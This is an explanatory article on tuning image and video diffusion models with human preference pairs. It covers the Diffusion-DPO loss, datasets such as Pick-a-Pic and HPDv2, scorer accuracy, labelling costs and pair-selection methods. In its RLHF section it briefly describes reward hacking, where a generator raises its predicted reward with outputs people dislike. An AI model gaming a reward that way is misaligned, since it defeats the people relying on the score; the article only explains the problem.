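# Aligning image and video generators with human preferences using few or no annotated preference pairs

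## How image and video generators learn from preference pairs

Text-to-image and text-to-video generators are neural networks that turn a written prompt into a picture or a clip. Developers usually build them in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns from a very large collection of captioned images or videos until it can produce something plausible for almost any prompt. In post-training, developers adjust the network so that people like its outputs more. They usually do this with preference pairs, each of which is two outputs for the same prompt with the better one marked. A pair marked by a person is an annotated preference pair.

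Annotated pairs are expensive to collect in large numbers, so researchers have looked for ways to tune a generator with few or none. Much of that work takes its formulas, datasets and evaluation methods from Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023. Diffusion-DPO combines the way a diffusion model learns to remove noise with direct preference optimization (DPO), a training shortcut from language modelling.

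### Training by removing noise

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. Training runs the other way. Take a captioned image $x_0$, pick a noise level $t$ at random, draw random noise $\epsilon$, and mix the two:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

The numbers $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set how much image and how much noise the mixture contains at level $t$. The network, with weights $\theta$, takes the noisy image $x_t$, the noise level $t$ and the caption $c$, and predicts the added noise $\epsilon$ as $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$. The training loss is the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2$, averaged over images, noise levels and draws of noise. To save computation, many text-to-image models apply the same arithmetic to a compressed version of the image.

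Generation starts from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the sampler removes part of it, and the network predicts again from the slightly cleaner result. Coarse structure appears first and fine detail later. The full chain has between a hundred and a thousand steps, though fast samplers use far fewer.

Flow-matching models are closely related to diffusion models. They mix an image $x_0$ with noise $\epsilon$ along a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$, and predict the line's direction, $\epsilon - x_0$ (*ColorFLUX*, 2026). To generate an image, they start from noise and follow the predicted direction backwards.

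Neither loss measures what people like. Both train the network to match its training data, including dull photographs and careless captions. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting images as technically plausible but missing part of a complicated prompt or the artistic effect the user had in mind. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2024) adds badly drawn hands and faces to these faults. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) made the same point about language models, using the example of a coding assistant. The assistant should recognise the programming mistakes that are common in its training data, but its users want code like that of the rare good programmer in the same data.

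There is some direct evidence that people don't necessarily prefer images that more closely resemble real ones. In a small test, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, generated images with nine models for 100 captions of ordinary photographs and asked people to compare the results. They also computed each model's Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. The ranking by FID had a correlation of −0.900 with the human ranking, so the models that came closer to real photographs tended to please people less. One likely cause is the guidance scale, a sampling setting that controls how tightly the image is tied to the prompt. High values worsen FID, but people usually prefer the images they produce.

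### From comparisons to a training objective

A preference pair records an order, while training needs a number to push up or down. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, supplies one. It assumes that every output $x$ for a prompt $c$ has a hidden reward $r(c, x)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one output to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$p(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c, x^w) - r(c, x^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

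Here $w$ and $l$ stand for winner and loser. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1.5 gives 82%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt.

The older way to use this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that predicts $r(c, x)$, by making the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. They then tune the generator to maximise

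$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(c, x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(x \mid c)$ is the probability that the tuned model produces output $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the generator from before tuning. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's outputs have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized.

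The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only near the outputs it learned from. A generator that moves too far from those outputs can raise its predicted reward by producing images that people do not like, which is called reward hacking. The penalty also keeps the generator from collapsing onto a few high-scoring outputs. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025), a small $\beta$ allows more reward but reduces diversity and stability, while a large $\beta$ is safer but limits the gain in reward.

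Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model. The objective above has an exact solution on paper:

$$\pi^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)\, \exp\!\big(r(c, x)/\beta\big)$$

The best possible model takes the reference model's probability for each output and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. The constant $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible output, so the formula is of little direct use for generation. But it can be solved for the reward:

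$$r(c, x) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(x \mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. The winner and the loser share a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry gap, and what remains is a loss that contains only the generator and its frozen copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x^w \mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x^l \mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l \mid c)}\right)\right]$$

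DPO training resembles supervised learning on a stored set of pairs. It doesn't require a separate reward model or new samples from the generator. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on language models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that it beat a standard RLHF method at controlling sentiment and matched or improved on it in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

### Why a diffusion model needs a different formula

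Computing the DPO loss requires the probability of a particular output. A language model's output probability can be computed exactly by multiplying the probabilities of the successive words. For a diffusion model, the probability is a total over all the sequences of noisy intermediate images that could end in the same picture, and there are too many to add up. Lai and colleagues note that the probability can also be computed through the differential equation behind the sampler, but this takes a lot of computation, and gradients that pass through a whole sampling run tend to vanish or explode.

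Diffusion-DPO replaces the missing probability with something any diffusion model can compute cheaply. The derivation takes four steps.

1. **Score the path.** The method assigns the reward to a whole denoising sequence, from pure noise to finished image. The closed-form solution and the cancellation of $Z(c)$ work just as before. Each denoising step depends only on the one before it, so the log-ratio for a path breaks up into a sum of log-ratios for single steps.
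2. **Train on one step at a time.** The sum has hundreds of terms, for two images and two models. But the function $-\log\sigma$ is convex, and Jensen's inequality says that for a convex function the average of the values is at least the value at the average. It follows that drawing a single step at random, and multiplying its term by the number of steps, gives an upper bound on the loss. Training lowers the bound.
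3. **Use added noise for the path.** Strictly, the noisy images should come from paths along which the tuned model itself would have reached the stored picture, and there is no practical way to sample those. Diffusion-DPO adds noise to the stored picture, exactly as in pretraining.
4. **Turn probabilities into errors.** Each denoising step draws from a bell curve centred on a value that the network computes, and the logarithm of a bell curve is a squared distance. The log-ratio for a step therefore becomes the reference model's squared error minus the tuned model's, times a factor that depends on the noise level.

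The third step, which substitutes stored images with added noise for the model's own intermediate images, draws objections. Karthik, Coskun and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, treat the finished loss as equivalent to DPO apart from "a minor relaxation". Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, argue instead that a stored image with added noise may not resemble anything the model passes through during generation. In their controlled comparisons, training targets taken from actual denoising steps worked better. D3PO, a closely related method, avoids the substitution by taking its noisy images from the model's own sampling runs.

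### The loss, term by term

Write $e_\theta^w$ for the tuned model's squared error on the noised better image, $\|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^w, t, c)\|^2$, and $e_{\mathrm{ref}}^w$ for the reference model's error on the same noisy image. With $l$ for the worse image, the loss takes the compact form that *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) uses:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(-\beta\big[(e_\theta^w - e_{\mathrm{ref}}^w) - (e_\theta^l - e_{\mathrm{ref}}^l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

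- The first bracket, $e_\theta^w - e_{\mathrm{ref}}^w$, is the change in denoising error on the better image since tuning began. Training pushes it down. Some images and noise levels are hard for any model, and subtracting the reference error takes that difficulty out.
- The second bracket, $e_\theta^l - e_{\mathrm{ref}}^l$, is the same change for the worse image. It has a minus sign in front, so training pushes it up.
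- The scale $\beta$ converts small differences in error into units of reward. In this form it has absorbed the number of steps and the noise-level factor. A larger value lets a smaller departure from the reference model satisfy the loss, which is how the old penalty survives.
- The function $\sigma$ turns the gap into the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the recorded choice. The negative logarithm is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and grows as the probability falls.
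- The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over pairs, noise levels and draws of noise.

An image's implicit reward is $\beta(e_{\mathrm{ref}} - e_\theta)$. This is how much better the tuned model denoises the image than the reference model does, times a constant. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with this reward in place of a learned score. Each pair needs four noise predictions, two from each model, instead of the hundreds or thousands the path formula would need. Lai and colleagues suggest adding the same noise to both images, which makes the comparison less erratic.

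For example, suppose the scale is 500 and, at some noise level, the reference model has a squared error of 0.100 on both images of a pair, while the tuned model has an error of 0.098 on the better image and 0.101 on the worse one.

- Implicit reward of the better image: 500 × (0.100 − 0.098) = 1.0
- Implicit reward of the worse image: 500 × (0.100 − 0.101) = −0.5
- Modelled probability of the recorded preference: σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82
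- Loss: −ln 0.82 ≈ 0.20

Before tuning, the two models are identical, so the gap is zero, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The whole improvement comes from a 2% fall in one error and a 1% rise in the other. A pair also changes the weights less as the model gets it right, because the gradient is multiplied by the probability that the model still gives to the wrong order. That factor is 0.5 at the start and 0.18 in this example, and it would be 0.82 for a pair with the same gap in the wrong direction. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make a language model degenerate.

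The loss can be low even when tuning has made the model worse at denoising the preferred picture. If the tuned model's errors in the example were 0.102 and 0.105 instead, the implicit rewards would be −1.0 and −2.5, but the gap would still be 1.5 and the loss would still be 0.20. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) reports that in long Diffusion-DPO runs, the error on the preferred images can keep rising while the margin widens, and that the outputs drift towards oversaturated or distorted images.

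### Pick-a-Pic and the original experiment

The pairs for the first Diffusion-DPO models came from Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset that Kirstain and colleagues gathered through a web application. A visitor types a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The application replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the visitor chooses again, until they change the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues recruited visitors through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. They required a login, capped the number of choices per person and banned people who clicked implausibly fast. They wanted judgements from people who, unlike hired raters, had an image in mind when they wrote the prompt.

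By the time of their paper, the application had logged 968,965 rankings from 6,394 users. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 (a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5) and early variants of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). Later work mostly uses the second release. Karthik and colleagues count about 0.85 million preference pairs on nearly 58,000 prompts in it, and put the cost of collecting it at nearly $50,000.

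Wallace and colleagues used Diffusion-DPO to tune two open models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL. Human judges then compared images from the tuned SDXL with those from the original SDXL and from a version with an extra refinement stage, judging visual appeal and how well the images matched the prompt. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) reports that the method achieved state-of-the-art prompt adherence for its time. The survey also notes that dropping the reward model does not remove the biases of the people who chose between the images, and that the comparison does not establish an advantage on every type of prompt.

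Using SDXL made this a harder test than it may appear. According to *Diffusion-RPO* (2024), the images in Pick-a-Pic are much better than those Stable Diffusion 1.5 produces but worse than those from the finished SDXL. Plain fine-tuning on such images helped Stable Diffusion 1.5 a great deal but harmed SDXL. A model can still learn from a pair of images that are both worse than its own output, because the difference between them indicates how to improve.

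### The automatic scores

Human comparisons are slow to collect, so papers in this field rely on five automatic scores. Three of them (PickScore, HPS and ImageReward) are reward models trained on annotated pairs. The other two, the CLIP and LAION scores, are older and were not trained on comparisons. HPS stands for Human Preference Score, and its current version comes from *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023). CLIP is a network that converts images and texts into vectors in a shared space, where an image and a fitting caption are close together. LAION is an organisation that publishes open collections of captioned images.

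| Score | What it measures | What it learned from | Agreement with people on Pick-a-Pic | Agreement with people on HPS v2's own dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | How much users would favour the image for this prompt | 583,747 choices by Pick-a-Pic users | 70.5% | 79.8% |
| HPS v2 | The same, for hired raters | 645,090 choices between images from four generators and real photographs | 67.4% | 83.3% |
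| ImageReward | The same, for raters from an annotation company | 136,892 comparisons of images from six generators | 61.1% | 70.6% |
| CLIP score | How closely the image matches the prompt | Images with captions, no preferences | 60.8% | 71.2% |
| LAION aesthetic score | How attractive the image is, whatever the prompt | Ratings of single photographs and generated images | 56.8% | 72.6% |

The percentages, which Liu and colleagues collected from several papers, show how often each score agrees with people's choice of image. On Pick-a-Pic, where ties earn half a point, random guessing reaches 56.8%, so the aesthetic score is no better than chance. PickScore does slightly better than the 68.0% reached by people who had not written the prompts, but those people were friends and colleagues of the people who built the dataset, and they could not know what the user had wanted. PickScore and HPS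 v2 each lead the table on the dataset they came from, which suggests that each is partly fitted to one group of raters and one set of generators.

*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) reports all five scores for SDXL on Pick-a-Pic prompts before tuning, after plain supervised fine-tuning, and after Diffusion-DPO.

| Score | SDXL | Supervised fine-tuning | Diffusion-DPO |
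|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.2203 | 0.2224 | 0.2256 |
| HPS | 0.2661 | 0.2675 | 0.2709 |
| ImageReward | 0.511 | 0.583 | 0.758 |
| CLIP score | 0.361 | 0.362 | 0.372 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.989 | 5.924 | 5.989 |

Diffusion-DPO raises four of the five scores and leaves the aesthetic score unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning does slightly better here than *Diffusion-RPO* would predict, but it still trails Diffusion-DPO in every row. The rise in the CLIP score is some evidence of improvement because, as *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) points out, CLIP was not trained on human preferences. The rise in PickScore is weaker evidence, since PickScore and the tuned model were trained on the same users' choices.

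Larger developers soon took up the method. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, applied Diffusion-DPO to flow-matching models of 2 and 8 billion parameters. The developers kept the original weights fixed and trained small added matrices, for 4,000 steps on the smaller model and 2,000 on the larger. People compared images for 128 prompts, with about three votes per comparison, and preferred those from the tuned models. These images were generally more attractive, and any text in them was spelled better.

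For video, a noisy clip replaces the noisy image in the formula, and the rest stays the same. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) lists MovieGen, HunyuanVideo and Wan among the large video generators whose developers added RLHF or DPO after pretraining. Developers also began using more preference data. According to Karthik and colleagues, the released 2-billion-parameter version of Stable Diffusion 3 was trained with DPO on 3 million human preferences.

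## What preference pairs cost and what they leave out

Few developers have 3 million human preferences to train on. The cost of a smaller set depends mainly on how many people judge each pair and how long each judgement takes. A bigger budget can reduce some problems, such as careless labels, but does little about those that come from comparing two generated images.

### What four large datasets took to collect

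Three annotated datasets are in wide use besides Pick-a-Pic. For *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an annotation company's staff ranked 4 to 9 images per prompt. Wu and colleagues hired a team of 57 to build HPDv2, the dataset behind HPS v2. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) extended HPDv2 into HPDv3 by adding images from newer generators, professional photographs, and images from Midjourney, a commercial generator whose users had already picked their favourites. The counts below for the second release of Pick-a-Pic come from *FestDPO* (2026).

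| Dataset | Size | Who judged | Time | Quality control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic v2 | 851,293 pairs, 58,960 prompts | Unpaid users of a web application | Not reported | Login, a cap on choices per person, bans for implausibly fast choices |
| ImageReward | 136,892 pairs, 8,878 prompts | Staff of an annotation company | Two months | Entry test; inspectors checked every annotation |
| HPDv2 | 798,090 choices, 433,760 images | 50 annotators and 7 checkers | 80 days | Entry test on 300 groups of images; checkers reviewed at least 10% of tasks |
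| HPDv3 | 1.17 million pairs, 1.08 million images | 9 to 19 annotators per pair; Midjourney users for one part | Not reported | Entry test with a pass mark of 16 out of 20; the scorer's training used only pairs with over 95% confidence |

The number of pairs overstates the amount of human work. Ranking $k$ images yields $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so a ranking of four gives six. The 645,090 choices in the training set of HPDv2 come from 107,515 rankings, each by one person, and one careless ranking can spoil several pairs. The number of pairs can also overstate variety. Wu and colleagues found that 34.9% of the examples in the first release of Pick-a-Pic used a prompt that appeared more than 50 times, though such prompts made up only 4.7% of the distinct prompts.

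### Where the $50,000 figure comes from

The estimate of nearly $50,000 for Pick-a-Pic v2 works out at just under 6 cents for each of its 851,293 pairs. It is not a bill. In an appendix, Karthik and colleagues multiply 959,000 preferences by 5 cents and get $47,950. (The larger count probably includes ties.)

They took the 5-cent figure from *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023). But Otani and colleagues paid annotators 5 cents to rate a single image, not to compare two. Annotators rated how real the image looked and how well it matched its caption, on separate scales. The median task took 18 seconds, which makes about $10 an hour.

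The Pick-a-Pic paper gives no dollar figure. Kirstain and colleagues did not pay their users, and they thank several supporters, including Stability AI and a Google programme, for computing resources. The $50,000 is an estimate of what one paid label per pair would have cost at 2023 crowdworker rates. It excludes the cost of generating the images, platform fees and any additional labels for the same pair.

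### Estimating the price of a new dataset

A more complete estimate needs six numbers:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{N m}{q} \times \frac{s}{3600} \times w \times (1 + f)$$

Here $N$ is the number of usable pairs, $m$ is the number of people who judge each pair, and $q$ is the share of pairs that pass quality control. Each judgement takes $s$ seconds, the hourly wage is $w$, and the platform adds a fee $f$.

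Suppose a developer wants 100,000 usable pairs with three judgements each. Each judgement takes 18 seconds, annotators earn $10 an hour, and the platform adds a 20% fee. Xu and colleagues kept 136,892 of 177,304 candidate pairs, so 77% is a reasonable guess for the share that survives. The labels then cost about $23,000, or 23 cents per usable pair. With one judgement per pair, no fee and no discarded pairs, they would cost $5,000.

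Published hourly wages do not vary much. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) reports about $10 for choosing between two images or declaring a tie, and *BiVLC* (2024) reports $12. The time per judgement matters more:

- *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* (2023) paid 2 cents per multiple-choice question, at a nominal $16 an hour. With five annotators per sample, the bill still reached $13,433.55.
- *GenEval* (2023) spent $3,600 on 6,000 annotations, or 60 cents each with fees. Each annotator spent one to two minutes answering a series of questions about one image.
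- Video takes longer to watch, and *SLVMEval* (2026) paid about 71 cents per pair of clips.

The wages paid for HPDv2 give a rough check on the price of pairs. Annotators earned 20 yuan an hour and checkers 25. If all 57 people had worked 40 hours a week for the whole 80 days, they would have earned about 540,000 yuan in total. At seven yuan to the dollar, that is just under 10 cents per choice. The real cost was probably lower, since 22 of the 57 worked part time. HPDv3 must have needed far more labour per pair, because each pair received 9 to 19 judgements. At 5 cents each, those would cost between 45 and 95 cents, not counting the pairs that failed the agreement test.

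Companies can afford these sums, but university groups often can't. The money also buys labels for only one generation of images. Karthik and colleagues put the cost of a machine-labelled dataset on the same prompts at about $200.

### Datasets age

The images in Pick-a-Pic v2 are 512 pixels wide, while most newer generators produce 1,024. The newest Stable Diffusion model in HPDv2 is version 2.0. On Ma and colleagues' benchmark, their own scorer gives that model an average of −0.24, compared with 8.20 for SDXL and more than 10 for the later FLUX.1-dev and Kolors. A preference between two Stable Diffusion 2.0 images mostly shows which image's flaws are worse, and newer generators may no longer produce those flaws.

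Scorers trained on old pairs become less accurate on new images. PickScore agrees with people on 79.8% of test pairs in HPDv2 but 65.6% in HPDv3, and HPS v2 falls from 83.3% to 65.3%. Newer generators may not explain the whole drop, because HPDv3 also includes professional photographs. Noisier labels are a less likely cause, because annotators agreed more often on HPDv3 than on HPDv2.

An experiment by Karthik and colleagues suggests how much the images matter in training. They tuned SDXL with DPO on Pick-a-Pic v2, and separately on randomly labeled pairs, apparently from their own newer set of images. They then gave both models long prompts and had a vision model answer questions about what each picture contained. The score rose from 74.65 to 76.74 with the human labels and to 75.66 with the random ones. A separate measure of visual quality rose from 0.72 to 0.74 in both cases. Training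 on random labels therefore produced about half the improvement in prompt following that training on human labels did.

### Annotators disagree

Xu and colleagues measured agreement on 778 pairs. Two annotators chose the same image 65.3% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The researchers agreed with each other 71.2% of the time. Agreement was higher in HPDv2, at 78.1%, but it depended heavily on which generators made the images. Annotators agreed on 93.1% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the much weaker GLIDE, but on only 65.2% of those between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 1.4.

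The lower figure is more relevant to tuning, because a developer who samples both images from one good generator will get pairs of similar quality, which are the ones people disagree about.

Under a simple model, 65.3% agreement between annotators implies that more than a fifth of single labels are wrong. Assume that every pair has a right answer and that each annotator finds it with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. Two annotators then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so an agreement rate of 65.3% means that $p$ is about 0.78. A majority vote of three annotators would be right 87% of the time but would cost three times as much.

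Extra votes help less when people disagree because their tastes differ. The votes bring the label closer to the average taste, which may not match any particular user's. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) treats disagreement in Pick-a-Pic this way. It uses the dataset's anonymous user identifiers to fit a personalised reward for each of the 631 people with the most recorded choices, and tests each reward on 50 held-out pairs from that person.

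People also disagree because "better" covers several things. An image can be beautiful, free of errors or faithful to the prompt, and the label does not record which of these decided the choice. Some annotation teams settle the matter with written rules:

- Xu and colleagues told annotators that realism and harmlessness usually outweigh a match with the prompt. The prompt wins if one image clearly matches it better and is only slightly worse otherwise.
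- Wu and colleagues gave the example of a prompt for a cat with two horns. A clean picture of a cat with elf ears should rank above a blurry, malformed one, even though the horns are missing. Annotators were to rely on the prompt mainly when two images looked about equally good.

In HPDv2, prompt match is something close to a tie-breaker, which matters to a developer who wants a generator to follow instructions more closely. Pick-a-Pic has no such rule, but its preferences also mix prompt match with attractiveness. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chooses a more attractive image than CLIP does, sometimes one that matches the prompt less closely. *DynT2I-Eval* avoids the problem by asking about prompt match, perceptual quality and beauty separately, which requires more questions per pair.

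### The better image may still be a bad one

A preference label gives no information about how good the winner is. If one portrait shows a hand with six fingers and the other a hand with seven, the first may win, and training will treat it as the preferred example. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows winning images from Pick-a-Pic v2 with implausible details and unnatural colours.

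Such flaws were common in the images people labelled. Annotators for ImageReward marked body problems, such as distorted or duplicated limbs, in an average of 21% of images across prompt categories. If these problems were spread at random, about 4% of pairs would have one in both images. But they are concentrated in pictures of people, so the share is likely to be much higher for portraits.

Chen and colleagues also argue that the generators used to make a dataset limit what a model can learn from it. This is plainly true when a model is fine-tuned on the winners alone. It is less clear for Diffusion-DPO, which improved SDXL using images worse than SDXL's own. Still, a model that learns by comparing the two images in each pair can learn only about qualities that differ between them. If every face in a dataset has the same waxy skin, the model can't learn from the labels to prefer natural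 skin.

Their experiments give this argument some support. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, models tuned on pairs often produced smoother images or more consistent textures without a comparable gain in realism. However, the measure of realism is weak. It is the difference between an image's PickScores for the prompt prefixed with "Realistic photo" and the prompt prefixed with "CG render", and PickScore was itself trained on Pick-a-Pic.

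### More pairs bring modest gains to a scorer

Xu and colleagues trained their scorer on subsets of their data and measured how often it agreed with people:

| Training set size | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63.07% |
| 2,000 | 63.18% |
| 4,000 | 64.71% |
| 8,000 | 65.14% |

Using eight times as much data added about two percentage points. Replacing CLIP with BLIP, another network pretrained on images and text, added about as much with the data held fixed. Ma and colleagues gained more by replacing CLIP with a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, which raised accuracy on HPDv3 from 63.5% to more than 76%.

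Xu and colleagues expected further gains from more annotation. But their scorer's accuracy was already close to 65.3%, the rate at which annotators agree with each other, so noise in the test labels may hide some of the benefit. The effect of more annotation could also be different for a generator trained directly on pairs than for a scorer.

### What pairs do well

The usual argument for pairs is that comparing is easier than rating. Otani and colleagues agree and add that comparisons tend to be more consistent, although they did not test this and chose ratings for their own study. Asking which of two images is better also requires no rating scale, and their pilot shows how much agreement between raters can depend on a scale's wording. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees. With a generic five-point scale, alpha was 0.18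 for realism and 0.07 for prompt match. More specific wording raised the values to 0.39 and 0.26.

The measured advantage in consistency is smaller than this defence suggests. In the main study by Otani and colleagues, alpha for ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.48, depending on the prompts and the question. The agreement rates for comparisons in ImageReward and HPDv2 become about 0.31 and 0.56 when rescaled so that chance is 0. In *BiVLC*, where people picked the best of four images or none, five pairs of annotators averaged 0.49 on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure. The comparison is rough because these studies used different images and statistics, but the ranges for ratings and comparisons overlap.

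A firmer advantage of pairs is that they control for the prompt. ImageReward's annotators rated images from abstract prompts lowest and images of plants and landscapes higher. A model trained on such ratings could learn to favor landscapes, which doesn't help when the user has asked for something else. Two images for the same prompt share its difficulty, so a preference between them reflects the images themselves. Pairs also control for how strict or lenient an annotator is, since that affects both images equally.

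The format of the comparison matters too. Kirstain and colleagues tried showing users four images without the option of a tie, and two images with and without that option. Two images with the option of a tie produced the most agreement and kept users most engaged.

### Checking a claim of "no human preference data"

A claim that a method needs few or no annotated preference pairs can mean two different things. A pair-free objective is a training loss that does not compare two outputs, though its labels may still come from people. An annotation-free method collects no new human labels, but it may reuse old pairs or rely on models trained on them. Four questions help to find the human judgement in either kind of method.

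- Who chose the images? Chen and colleagues train on real photographs "without requiring manually annotated preference pairs", which is accurate. But the photographs come from HPDv3, whose makers took them from the internet and kept the top 10% in each category according to an aesthetic predictor. That predictor learned from human ratings.
- Who trained the scorer? Karthik and colleagues used no manual annotation to label their images. Four of their five scorers (PickScore, ImageReward, MPS and a version of HPS v2) learned from human comparisons. The datasets behind the original versions of the first two and HPS v2 contain more than 1.3 million of them.
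- Who picked the checkpoint? A training run produces many versions of a model, and choosing one by eye or by PickScore brings human preferences back in. The choice of settings can have the same effect. Wu and colleagues tuned the settings of HPS v2 for accuracy on the HPDv2 test set, so its 83.3% on that set is probably somewhat flattering.
- Are the labels repackaged pairs? A developer can take Pick-a-Pic, mark every winner as liked and every loser as disliked, and train with a loss that needs no pairs. Every label would still come from a comparison, and the result would not show that the method works with likes collected one image at a time. Reusing the images alone is different. For one controlled test, *Personalize at Test Time* kept image pairs from Pick-a-Pic but replaced the human choices with labels computed from an artificial reward.

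## Getting more out of a small number of human judgements

A developer who can pay for a few hundred or a few thousand judgements has better options than running Diffusion-DPO on randomly chosen pairs. They can choose more informative pairs, ask people about the model's current images, or learn more from each answer. Published methods vary in how many human judgements they really save, because several rely on a scorer trained on hundreds of thousands of earlier ones.

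### Choosing which pairs to train on

Most pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2 are close calls. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, scored the images with PickScore and found that the two scores in a pair usually differed little. In such pairs the images often differ only in style, and another annotator might well choose the other one. Their method, FiFA, favours pairs with a clear difference. It gives each pair an importance score:

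$$|r(c, x^w) - r(c, x^l)| + \alpha\, q(c) + \gamma \log d(c)$$

- The first term is the gap between the two images' rewards, according to a reward model such as PickScore.
- The term $q(c)$ is a language model's rating of the prompt from 0 to 10. Clear, harmless prompts of suitable difficulty rate highest.
- The term $d(c)$ is the distance between the prompt and a near neighbour in a space of text embeddings, so unusual prompts score higher.

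Yang and colleagues set both weights, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, to 0.5. They then kept the 5,000 highest-scoring pairs out of about 850,000 (0.6%), with a cap on the number of pairs per prompt. The results below are for Pick-a-Pic test prompts, with PickScore and HPS multiplied by 100.

| Model | Training pairs | GPU hours | PickScore | HPS | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | – | 20.82 | 26.26 | 5.32 |
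| | 850,000 | 56.2 | 21.19 | 26.37 | 5.42 |
| | 5,000 | 13.6 | 21.64 | 26.95 | 5.52 |
| SDXL | None | – | 22.23 | 26.85 | 5.83 |
| | 850,000 | 1,760.4 | 22.73 | 27.32 | 5.82 |
| | 5,000 | 18.3 | 22.76 | 27.42 | 5.89 |

Three annotators per prompt also compared the two tuned versions of SDXL on 400 prompts. They preferred the FiFA version 54.8% of the time and the full-data version 37.0%. This is better evidence than the PickScore column, since FiFA also uses PickScore to select the pairs. When Yang and colleagues filtered HPDv2 with HPS v2 instead, tuning on the filtered set rather than the full set raised SDXL's HPS from 26.98 to 27.26 but lowered its PickScore from 22.32 to 22.24, just below the untuned model's 22.28.

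For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the FiFA run also used a learning rate ten times higher and much smaller batches, so some of its advantage may come from these settings rather than its data.

FiFA saves computation, and it could also save labels if the developer already has a scorer such as PickScore. The formula uses the size of the reward gap and ignores which image won, so the developer could apply it before any labelling and have people judge only the selected pairs. However, FiFA also keeps pairs in which the label contradicts a large gap, and some of those labels are mistakes.

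Selecting pairs only by reward gap can leave a narrow, easy dataset. It lowered the average prompt rating from 6.81 to 5.71 and reduced the variety of words in the prompts, which is why FiFA has the other two terms. The rating term also affects safety. After training on all of Pick-a-Pic v2, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced many more harmful images for neutral prompts such as "a woman standing", while the FiFA version produced fewer than the untuned model. But no prompt term can recover a subtle difference that the reward model does not detect, such as a slightly wrong hand.

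Evidence from language models supports choosing hard pairs instead. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) measures a pair's difficulty by the gap between its implicit rewards. Reward models trained on the selected 10% of the data beat models trained on all of it in more than two thirds of cases. For images, however, Yang and colleagues found that pairs with small reward gaps gave the worst results of any selection they tried. Label noise may explain the difference. A hard pair is useful if its label is right, but people often disagree about similar images.

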